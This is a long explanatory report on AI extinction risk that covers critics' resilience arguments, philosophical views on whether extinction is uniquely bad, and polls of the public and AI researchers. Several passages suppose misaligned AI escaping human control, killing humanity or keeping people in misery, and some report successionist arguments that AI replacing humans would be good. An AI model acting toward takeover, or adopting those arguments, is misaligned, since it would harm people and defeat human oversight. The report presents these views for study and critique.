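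But resilience partly means recovering from harm, and nobody can recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers knew which measurements would settle the question. AI researchers have no equally reliable test, and governments have to make decisions in the meantime.

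Much of the resilience agenda could still appeal to people who disagree about extinction. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason. If AI is unlike earlier technologies, it is even more important that defenders keep up with attackers. This is close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas recommended. The two sides would probably still disagree about open models, which spread defensive tools but also put powerful AI beyond anyone's control.

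### What the critics wrote in 2026

*Democratising Risk* and the Noema and Brookings articles appeared before 2026, but Narayanan and Kapoor have returned to the subject several times since. In May the Knight First Amendment Institute published their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a response to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unexpected abilities could justify extraordinary limits on what companies release.

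Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They warn that such policies tend to expand. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce might first restrict open models, then require a license for each new model, and eventually control what researchers could publish. They give the example of encryption software, which the US government restricted because criminals could use it. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

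They do not expect the transition to be "smooth by default", however, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids face real danger from cyberattacks. Restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a short time, but they say open models are only months behind. They also acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies to work well together, and that US federal agencies often fail to do so. This is a serious practical problem because a president can restrict AI companies much more easily than Congress and dozens of agencies can strengthen every hospital and power grid.

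In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the view of AI as normal technology holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said people should take it seriously. In August, he and Kapoor published early evidence that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, their index of essays. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that existential threats were valid to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them. He still expected AI's effects to take decades.

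Narayanan and Kapoor have become clearer about what could change their minds, but they still prefer resilience to a policy built around extreme outcomes. Their 2025 essay had already advised governments to be ready to change course. To follow that advice, a government would have to decide in advance what evidence of recursive self-improvement would justify changing course, and make sure that AI companies could not keep that evidence secret.

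## Is extinction bad by everyone's values, and is it the worst outcome?

Even critics such as Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. On almost any moral view, killing eight billion people against their will would be a terrible wrong, for the same reasons that killing one person is. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls it the "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Most philosophers who would like humanity to end also accept this view.

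Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct violently would be bad. People disagree about whether being extinct, with nobody coming afterwards, is a further loss.

### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit isolated this disagreement with a thought experiment comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Almost everyone would rank these from best to worst in that order, but people can disagree about which gap is larger. According to Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was larger than the gap between peace and the 99% war, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

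With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them would kill about 7.9 billion, and a war that kills everyone would kill 80 million more. If only deaths matter, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars.

On the total view, which total utilitarians hold, the well-being of future people counts as much as that of people alive now. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years. Nearly all of them could still live if the survivors of the 99% war rebuilt, but none could if the last 80 million people were killed too. If a life that never begins counts as much as a life lost, the gap between the two wars is more than 60,000 times as large as the gap between peace and the 99% war.

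That figure holds only if the survivors recover. If they had only an even chance of recovering, the 99% war would destroy half the expected future, or 250 trillion lives, and the two gaps would be almost equal. A total utilitarian who doubted that 80 million scattered survivors could rebuild would therefore have nearly as much reason to prevent the 99% war as to save those survivors.

Some philosophers who give great weight to the far future use much larger numbers. Torres reports an estimate that at least 10^58 digital people could live in computer simulations across the universe. Eight billion deaths are a negligible fraction of that number, which could be a reason to distrust the method.

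On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who never exist miss nothing, so a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% of people only because of the 80 million extra deaths. Jan Narveson, who held such a view, concluded that humanity has no duty to keep itself going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, in which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction did not harm anyone alive against their will, nobody would have grounds to reject a principle that allowed it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view, calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". All three philosophers could condemn a war that killed everyone.

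Torres, who broadly sides with Narveson on this question, still considers a catastrophe that killed everyone the worst possible, because no other could have as many victims. If people knew it was coming, it might also cause a special kind of despair, because they could no longer comfort each other with the thought that the world would go on. If an AI system killed everyone instantly, painlessly and without warning, a person-affecting theorist who agreed with Epicurus that death cannot harm the person who dies might find nothing bad in it, but anyone who thinks that death does harm that person would still condemn it.

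Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On such a view, a war that killed 99% of people would be horrific. A war that killed everyone would add more suffering but would also prevent all later human suffering, so it might even be better than the war that left 1% alive.

The result depends on how much extra weight suffering gets. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a typical future life contains 10 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, the life's net value is 6 units. If it counts ten times as much, the net value is zero, and at any higher weight it would be better if the life never began. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts the weight at roughly 4 to 10, so by his estimate this life falls somewhere between clearly worth creating and neutral.

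Greaves concludes that it is controversial whether premature human extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. She adds that people who doubt that it would be so bad would probably still regard some other outcomes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, as catastrophes. For them, a policy of preventing a wider range of catastrophes is easier to accept than one of preventing extinction alone.

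### Reasons other than future well-being

People who reject the total view can still think the last 1% matters enormously. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last. Singing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness all depend on people, so anyone who values them has a reason to be dismayed by extinction, even without adding up the happiness of people who might exist in a million years.

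Torres describes several others. Humanity would leave projects unfinished, such as world peace or a complete scientific theory of the universe. Hans Jonas thought that humans are the only known creatures who can take moral responsibility, and that morality would therefore disappear with them. Günther Anders wrote that extinction would cause the dead to die a second time, because nobody would be left to remember them.

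These arguments give more people reason to oppose extinction, but they don't all favor the same future. A small population that lasted could keep singing and telling jokes, but a total utilitarian would want a much larger one. Some of the arguments would also be weaker if AI systems finished humanity's scientific work and remembered the dead.

### What people think when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. In larger experiments, they asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible.

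The researchers then asked participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst which was greater, the difference between no catastrophe and 80% or the difference between 80% and 100%. They say that someone who chooses the second finds extinction "uniquely bad".

Each participant from the general public saw one of five versions. The basic version described people dying and did not mention the future. A second replaced people with zebras, and in a third the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth included a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

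| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | — | — |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | — | — |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | — | — |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad. Among the public, every increase over the basic version was statistically significant except the American increase for the sterility version. The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

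Parfit was right that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think participants in their study focused on the victims and neglected the long-term consequences. That would explain why more of them found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when the text they read mentioned the future. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. The researchers suggest that more people might agree if they thought harder about it, though the correlation could have other explanations.

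Besides describing a better future, the utopia version guaranteed that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe and stressed that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Both additions could push people toward Parfit's answer, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from the promise of happiness.

The table also leaves out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. In the basic version, they made up 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students. Some may have misread the question, but others may have thought that total extinction would be better than leaving a fifth of humanity to live in a ruined world.

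The high figures in the last column come from a small group the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media. These figures fit Cremer and Kemp's complaint that people who work on existential risk have unusual moral views, since the people most committed to preventing extinction judge it very differently from the public, at least on this question.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated the simpler question of whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither, but not Parfit's comparison.

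| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 (185 people) | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| US, 2024 (251 people) | 66% | 27% | 7% |

A majority in each sample considered extinction bad, but about three in ten did not. The question didn't say how humanity would end, which may have affected the answers, since most participants pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. Their strongest reasons were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Many people therefore care about the future, even if it doesn't dominate their answer to Parfit's question.

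People can also think extinction is bad without making its prevention their top priority. In the 2022 survey, 63% of Americans agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when the 2024 participants had to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in 2022 put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for prevention to be the highest priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

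Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. Some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which lowered their bar for extinction to a median chance of 9.5%, compared with 20% in a control group, but their priorities hardly changed. A short lesson on multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change them either. The samples came from online survey platforms and are too small for precise national estimates, but the results suggest that people can share a moral judgment about extinction without accepting the priorities its advocates draw from it.

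### People who think extinction could be good

David Benatar argues that it is better never to be born. In his view, the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A world without people would therefore have one advantage and no drawback. A total utilitarian would reject the claim about pleasure, because they count absent pleasure as a loss even if nobody is deprived of it.

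Benatar accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction". He even thinks the last generation might be so miserable that people could be justified in having some children to make the decline more gradual.

Todd May thinks human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. He writes in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* that it would simply be good if the only consideration were the suffering humans cause animals, but humans also create art, do science and wonder at the world in ways that other animals cannot. In an excerpt from his later book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, on the blog Delight Springs (2026), he compares humanity to King Lear and Oedipus, who brought about their own ruin.

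People could come to treat animals better, which would weaken the argument for extinction. The argument also applies poorly to many AI catastrophes, because a system that made the Earth unlivable for humans would probably kill most other animals too and end any chance of people helping them.

Some people would approve of the killing itself. Torres cites the Gaia Liberation Front, which regards humanity as a cancer on the biosphere and has urged radicals to exterminate humans. Torres considers such groups unrepresentative even of people who favor extinction.

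### Replacement by AI

Some people would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces the idea that AI could be a desirable successor to writings by Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. Derek Shiller gives a careful version of the argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
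2. These minds need not share human defects such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and the decline that comes with age.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would produce more well-being if they supported artificial creatures instead of humans.

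Shiller concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction. He defends the third step of his argument by comparing it to the duty, which most people already accept, not to do great harm to future generations for a small gain. He sees no clear line between refusing to make the future worse and making it better.

The first step is the most open to challenge. Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious and doesn't defend the claim, because doing so would take him too far into the philosophy of mind. If he is wrong, people might replace themselves with machines that feel nothing, which is one of the disasters Ord warns about.

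Shiller also excludes force. AI successors could replace humans over generations, with each generation having fewer human children, and nobody would have to die early or give up the right to reproduce. *Why I am not a successionist* would still reject this, because it prefers a future with human descendants even if AI successors would produce more total well-being. Shiller finds this attachment to our own species understandable but sees no strong justification for it, though people who love their families may not think such attachments need one.

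Robin Hanson tries to extend this attachment to AI. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on Overcoming Bias, he argues that AI systems are literally our descendants because they inherit so much of our culture, and that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants. But kinship is not enough to make a successor acceptable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that Nazis were human too, and that people would worry if they expected the next generation to be Nazis.

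Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems using rewards. According to *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, in 2015 he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The same piece says that Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction from AI as "speciesist". In a later interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton still considered succession by AI or augmented humans inevitable, arguing that nobody governs the whole world and the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. But he said people should seek change that is "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

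These ideas have some following in the AI industry. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could remain a tool. But some people who would give AI a great deal of power don't want it to replace humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* condemns AI systems that would kill humans or override their interests, but defends the possibility that aligned AI could govern on people's behalf, for example as an elected president.

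Successor views also make the apparent agreement on extinction less reliable. Torres notes that some philosophers use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. Two people could then sign the same statement against human extinction even if one of them is trying to build a species that would replace biological humans.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

If extinction leaves a world with no human happiness or suffering, a future filled with suffering could be worse. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk". For example, a permanent regime might torture its subjects, or companies might run vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer. Technology that could support 10^58 happy digital people could also support that many miserable ones.

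A total utilitarian would consider a future worse than extinction if its suffering outweighed its happiness. Many person-affecting theorists could agree, because the victims would exist and their lives would be bad for them. People who disagree about whether extinction deprives future generations of anything can therefore still agree that some outcomes would be worse than extinction.

A policy that only minimizes the risk of extinction could make these futures more likely, because they can happen only if people survive or leave successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if humanity escaped extinction, it would have a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of a terrible one. Preventing extinction would still be worthwhile in expectation unless the terrible future was more than nine times as bad as the good one was good. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness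 might think it was that bad.

MacAskill argues that a world that comes close to extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or poorly governed, so if it survives, its future will probably be less good than average.

Some safeguards could also turn an extinction into something worse. Suppose developers design an AI system to keep humans alive but fail to specify how they should live. If people lost control of it, the system might keep them in permanent misery, whereas a system without the safeguard would have let them die. Policymakers who aimed only to prevent extinction would have to count this as an improvement, and they would give no weight to the suffering of digital minds.

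None of this makes extinction a safe alternative. Many measures, such as keeping AI systems under human control, could reduce both extinction risk and s-risks. MacAskill thinks s-risks might be the top priority under some values, but he suspects making good futures better is generally more important, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something terrible, and because he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. Still, a government that aims to prevent extinction can check whether a proposed safeguard would leave survivors in conditions worse than death, and reject it if so.

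### How far the agreement goes

The views in this debate are closest to agreement about extinction in which people die suddenly and against their will, and they differ more about extinction that happens because people choose to have no more children.

| View | Everyone is killed | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, if the future would be good | Terrible, mostly because of the lost future | Also terrible |
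| Person-affecting view | Terrible because of the deaths | Not bad if nobody suffers |
| Scheffler's view | Terrible, and the end of much that people value | Still a great loss |
| Benatar | Wrong | Good |
| Shiller | Not justified | Good if artificial beings with better lives take over |

Critch and Krueger were largely right that people readily agree on preventing extinction, as long as it is sudden and involuntary. But people share an objection to the killing, and they condemn a war that kills 99% of humanity almost as strongly as one that kills everyone. This objection gives policymakers a strong reason to prevent AI from killing people on a vast scale. To treat extinction as far worse than a disaster that leaves 80 million survivors, policymakers would also need a judgment about the value of the future, which most people in the experiments did not make unprompted.

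## How many people think AI threatens human survival, and what they want done

A government is unlikely to organize policy around preventing AI from killing all of humanity unless people think this could happen, agree that preventing it matters more than other problems, and choose a policy. Polls find broad agreement that AI might end humanity. Far fewer people consider preventing this the top priority, and support for new policies shrinks as the policies become stricter.

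### The public in 2026

In September 2026, several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI just after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one.

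These answers add up to the 63% in the Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But only 37% chose an answer stronger than "moderate", which might mean a 1% chance of everyone dying to one person and a 30% chance to another. Some people may also have taken "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilization rather than the death of every human.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found even more concern. 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question measures how worried people are, not how likely they think extinction is, and a person can reasonably be very worried about a 2% chance of extinction.

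The share drops sharply when pollsters ask whether extinction is *likely*. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
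| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant | 37% |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | The same, or the risk is moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The same person could give all four answers, so the polls do not contradict each other. Pollsters asked different questions before and after the September warnings, so the polls cannot show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind about extinction. Broader attitudes toward AI changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing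 enough*, found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, an increase within the poll's margin of error.

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, found that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. A politician who talks only about AI escaping human control therefore leaves out the danger that worries more voters.

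Public First also polled adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. More than half in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Romanian news outlet Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. The share was close to two-thirds in Canada, Britain and France, as in the United States. All six countries are rich and Western, so the results are weak evidence about opinion in China or India.

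### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known figures for expert opinion come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In the fall of 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", to check whether wording affected the answers. Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

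| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, once AI surpasses humans at every task | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

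The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The median in the second row of the table is twice the median in the first, but it should not be higher. If people fail to control an advanced AI system and it kills everyone, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the first question covers everything in the second and more. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a cause in the second question may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

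All these questions combine extinction with other outcomes. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, defends their methods in the group's *FAQ* but concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share was low, because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments. Headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the result. The survey is better evidence of concern about existential catastrophe in the wider sense.

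The survey is also three years old. Respondents as a group expected AI to need 27 years to reach an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By September 2026, the L.A. Times was reporting that people were already using AI to answer complex mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

Researchers who expect faster progress do not necessarily expect more danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of surpassing humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment did not change. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and the results are "coming soon", according to the FAQ.

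### Whether the questions inflate the answers

Some researchers think that asking for a probability of extinction makes people take the possibility more seriously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume AI would one day outperform humans at everything. That assumption appears in the broad question about long-run effects, but not in the three direct questions about extinction.

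Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. This is a fair criticism of how meaningful the answers are, but more detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates, since the question that mentioned loss of control had the highest median.

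The most dramatic framing effect appeared in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as a warning about their own results. Two groups of college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the other group's.

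Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers are off by that much. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and she knows of only one study that has found such a large effect. Her argument makes it unlikely that most researchers meant a tiny probability, but it doesn't make 5% a reliable estimate, and she says that people should treat the answers as rough guesses.

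Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, since 85% of those invited did not. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and by saying in the invitation only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners cannot have produced that figure on their own.

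### Why some groups give much higher numbers

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

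These leaders know the arguments well, but they were unlikely to include skeptics, because someone who thinks the danger is negligible would probably not build a career on it or attend such a meeting. Some of them distinguished between the question's two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

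Even higher estimates can come from people with no more expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, ten times the median from AI researchers, whose survey question the organizers had adapted. The audience had chosen to attend, which may explain part of the gap, but the questions also differed. The Harvard version referred to "unimpeded" AI development, and respondents picked a range instead of writing a number. The surveys were also separated by more than two years of AI progress.

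*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by teaching the arguments about AI safety to a random half of a group of AI experts and comparing the two halves' estimates of the risk.

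### The September 2026 warnings

The public warnings in September came from people who had helped build advanced AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of racing to build systems they could not fully understand or control. According to the L.A. Times, he wrote that AI developers sincerely believed their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, backed him.

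Coxon's deadline was about 2030 and Hubinger's was about 2036, and only Hubinger gave a probability. A summary above the L.A. Times article combined the two statements into a chance of more than 10% "this decade", which neither man had said.

Two well-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, then supported the warning, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Christiano co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. He warned of loss of control rather than extinction, saying he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

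Some skeptics told the L.A. Times that leading AI companies emphasize the dangers because they want regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge. A company that is ahead could also benefit if everyone had to slow down. Amodei published an essay in favor of a slowdown after the warnings, and The Blaze reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also supported pacing AI development.

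This explanation fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his job and accused his former employers of downplaying the power of what they were building. It's hard to see how that would have helped Anthropic win favorable rules. But sincere people can still be wrong, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment that nobody can check against a record of similar events. Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe is also an insider's impression rather than the result of a survey.

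Most Americans share some of the insiders' worries but don't trust the companies those insiders work for. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust may increase support for regulation, since people who doubt that companies will behave responsibly have more reason to want someone else to set the rules.

### Few people put extinction first

Believing that AI could end humanity has little effect on what people want politicians to work on. In the poll for The Argument, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and did name AI. They make up roughly a third of the voters who named AI, and the rest presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

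The poll let voters choose only two issues, and a voter may reasonably choose the cost of living over a danger they do not expect this year. The poll also took place three months before the September warnings. But its results agree with the earlier surveys by Coleman and colleagues, in which Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues.

People also rarely mention AI unprompted when asked what could cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, describes an older survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. More people might do so now, after years of news coverage, but the gap between 7% and Quinnipiac's 73% exists partly because people are more likely to agree that a danger is worrying than to think of it themselves.

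Open questions give similar results among AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories and put only 3.4% under existential risk.

| Greatest worry about AI | Share of answers |
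|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

Every share is small because there are so many categories. The last four rows add up to about 10%, though this may count some people twice because an answer could go into as many as three categories. The "malicious use" category might also include people who fear that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. Probably between 3% and 10% of researchers worried most about losing control of AI or about its most extreme consequences.

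This result is compatible with the survey by Grace and colleagues. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will someday end humanity and be certain that it is already spreading false information. If the false information worries her more, she would give the median answer of 5% in the Grace survey and name misinformation in the other. People asked for a probability may give a number even if they have never thought about the question, though their answers do show what they consider possible. An open question shows what is already on people's minds, but if respondents can name only one worry, it misses the others.

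O'Donovan and colleagues are right that few researchers treat extinction as their main concern, but their result does not show that the others dismiss the risk. Of the researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

Most people invited to either survey did not respond. AI Impacts criticizes the open-question survey for a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure includes all 7,595 of the 99,516 invited researchers who started the survey, and the lower one includes only the 4,260 who gave usable answers. The higher figure is probably the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' own 15%, which includes everyone who answered at least one question.

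In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but the definition they saw included work on making AI systems easier to understand, on policies to spread AI's benefits and, in some versions, on bias. Respondents also read a description of the problem of advanced AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want, and 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But they did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

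When safety leaders at the February 2026 summit were asked where the field should direct additional resources, 73% wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly toward spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, the scenario closest to human extinction. They were judging where extra effort would help most, so they may have thought that misaligned AI already received more attention.

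### Slower, paused or stopped

Americans strongly support some limits on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. These goals don't specify what a law would require, and support falls when pollsters describe more restrictive measures.

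| Policy or view | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac |
| Developing AI safely matters more than staying ahead of other countries | 73% | 23% | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Slowing AI development would be good | 55% | 13% | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Pause development instead of continuing | 48% | 31% | Politico/Public First |
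| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Another 47% preferred to slow down | Quinnipiac |

Poll results depend on the options offered. Politico's respondents could choose to pause or to continue, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down. Only 30% wanted companies to stop, but 77% wanted them to either stop or slow down.

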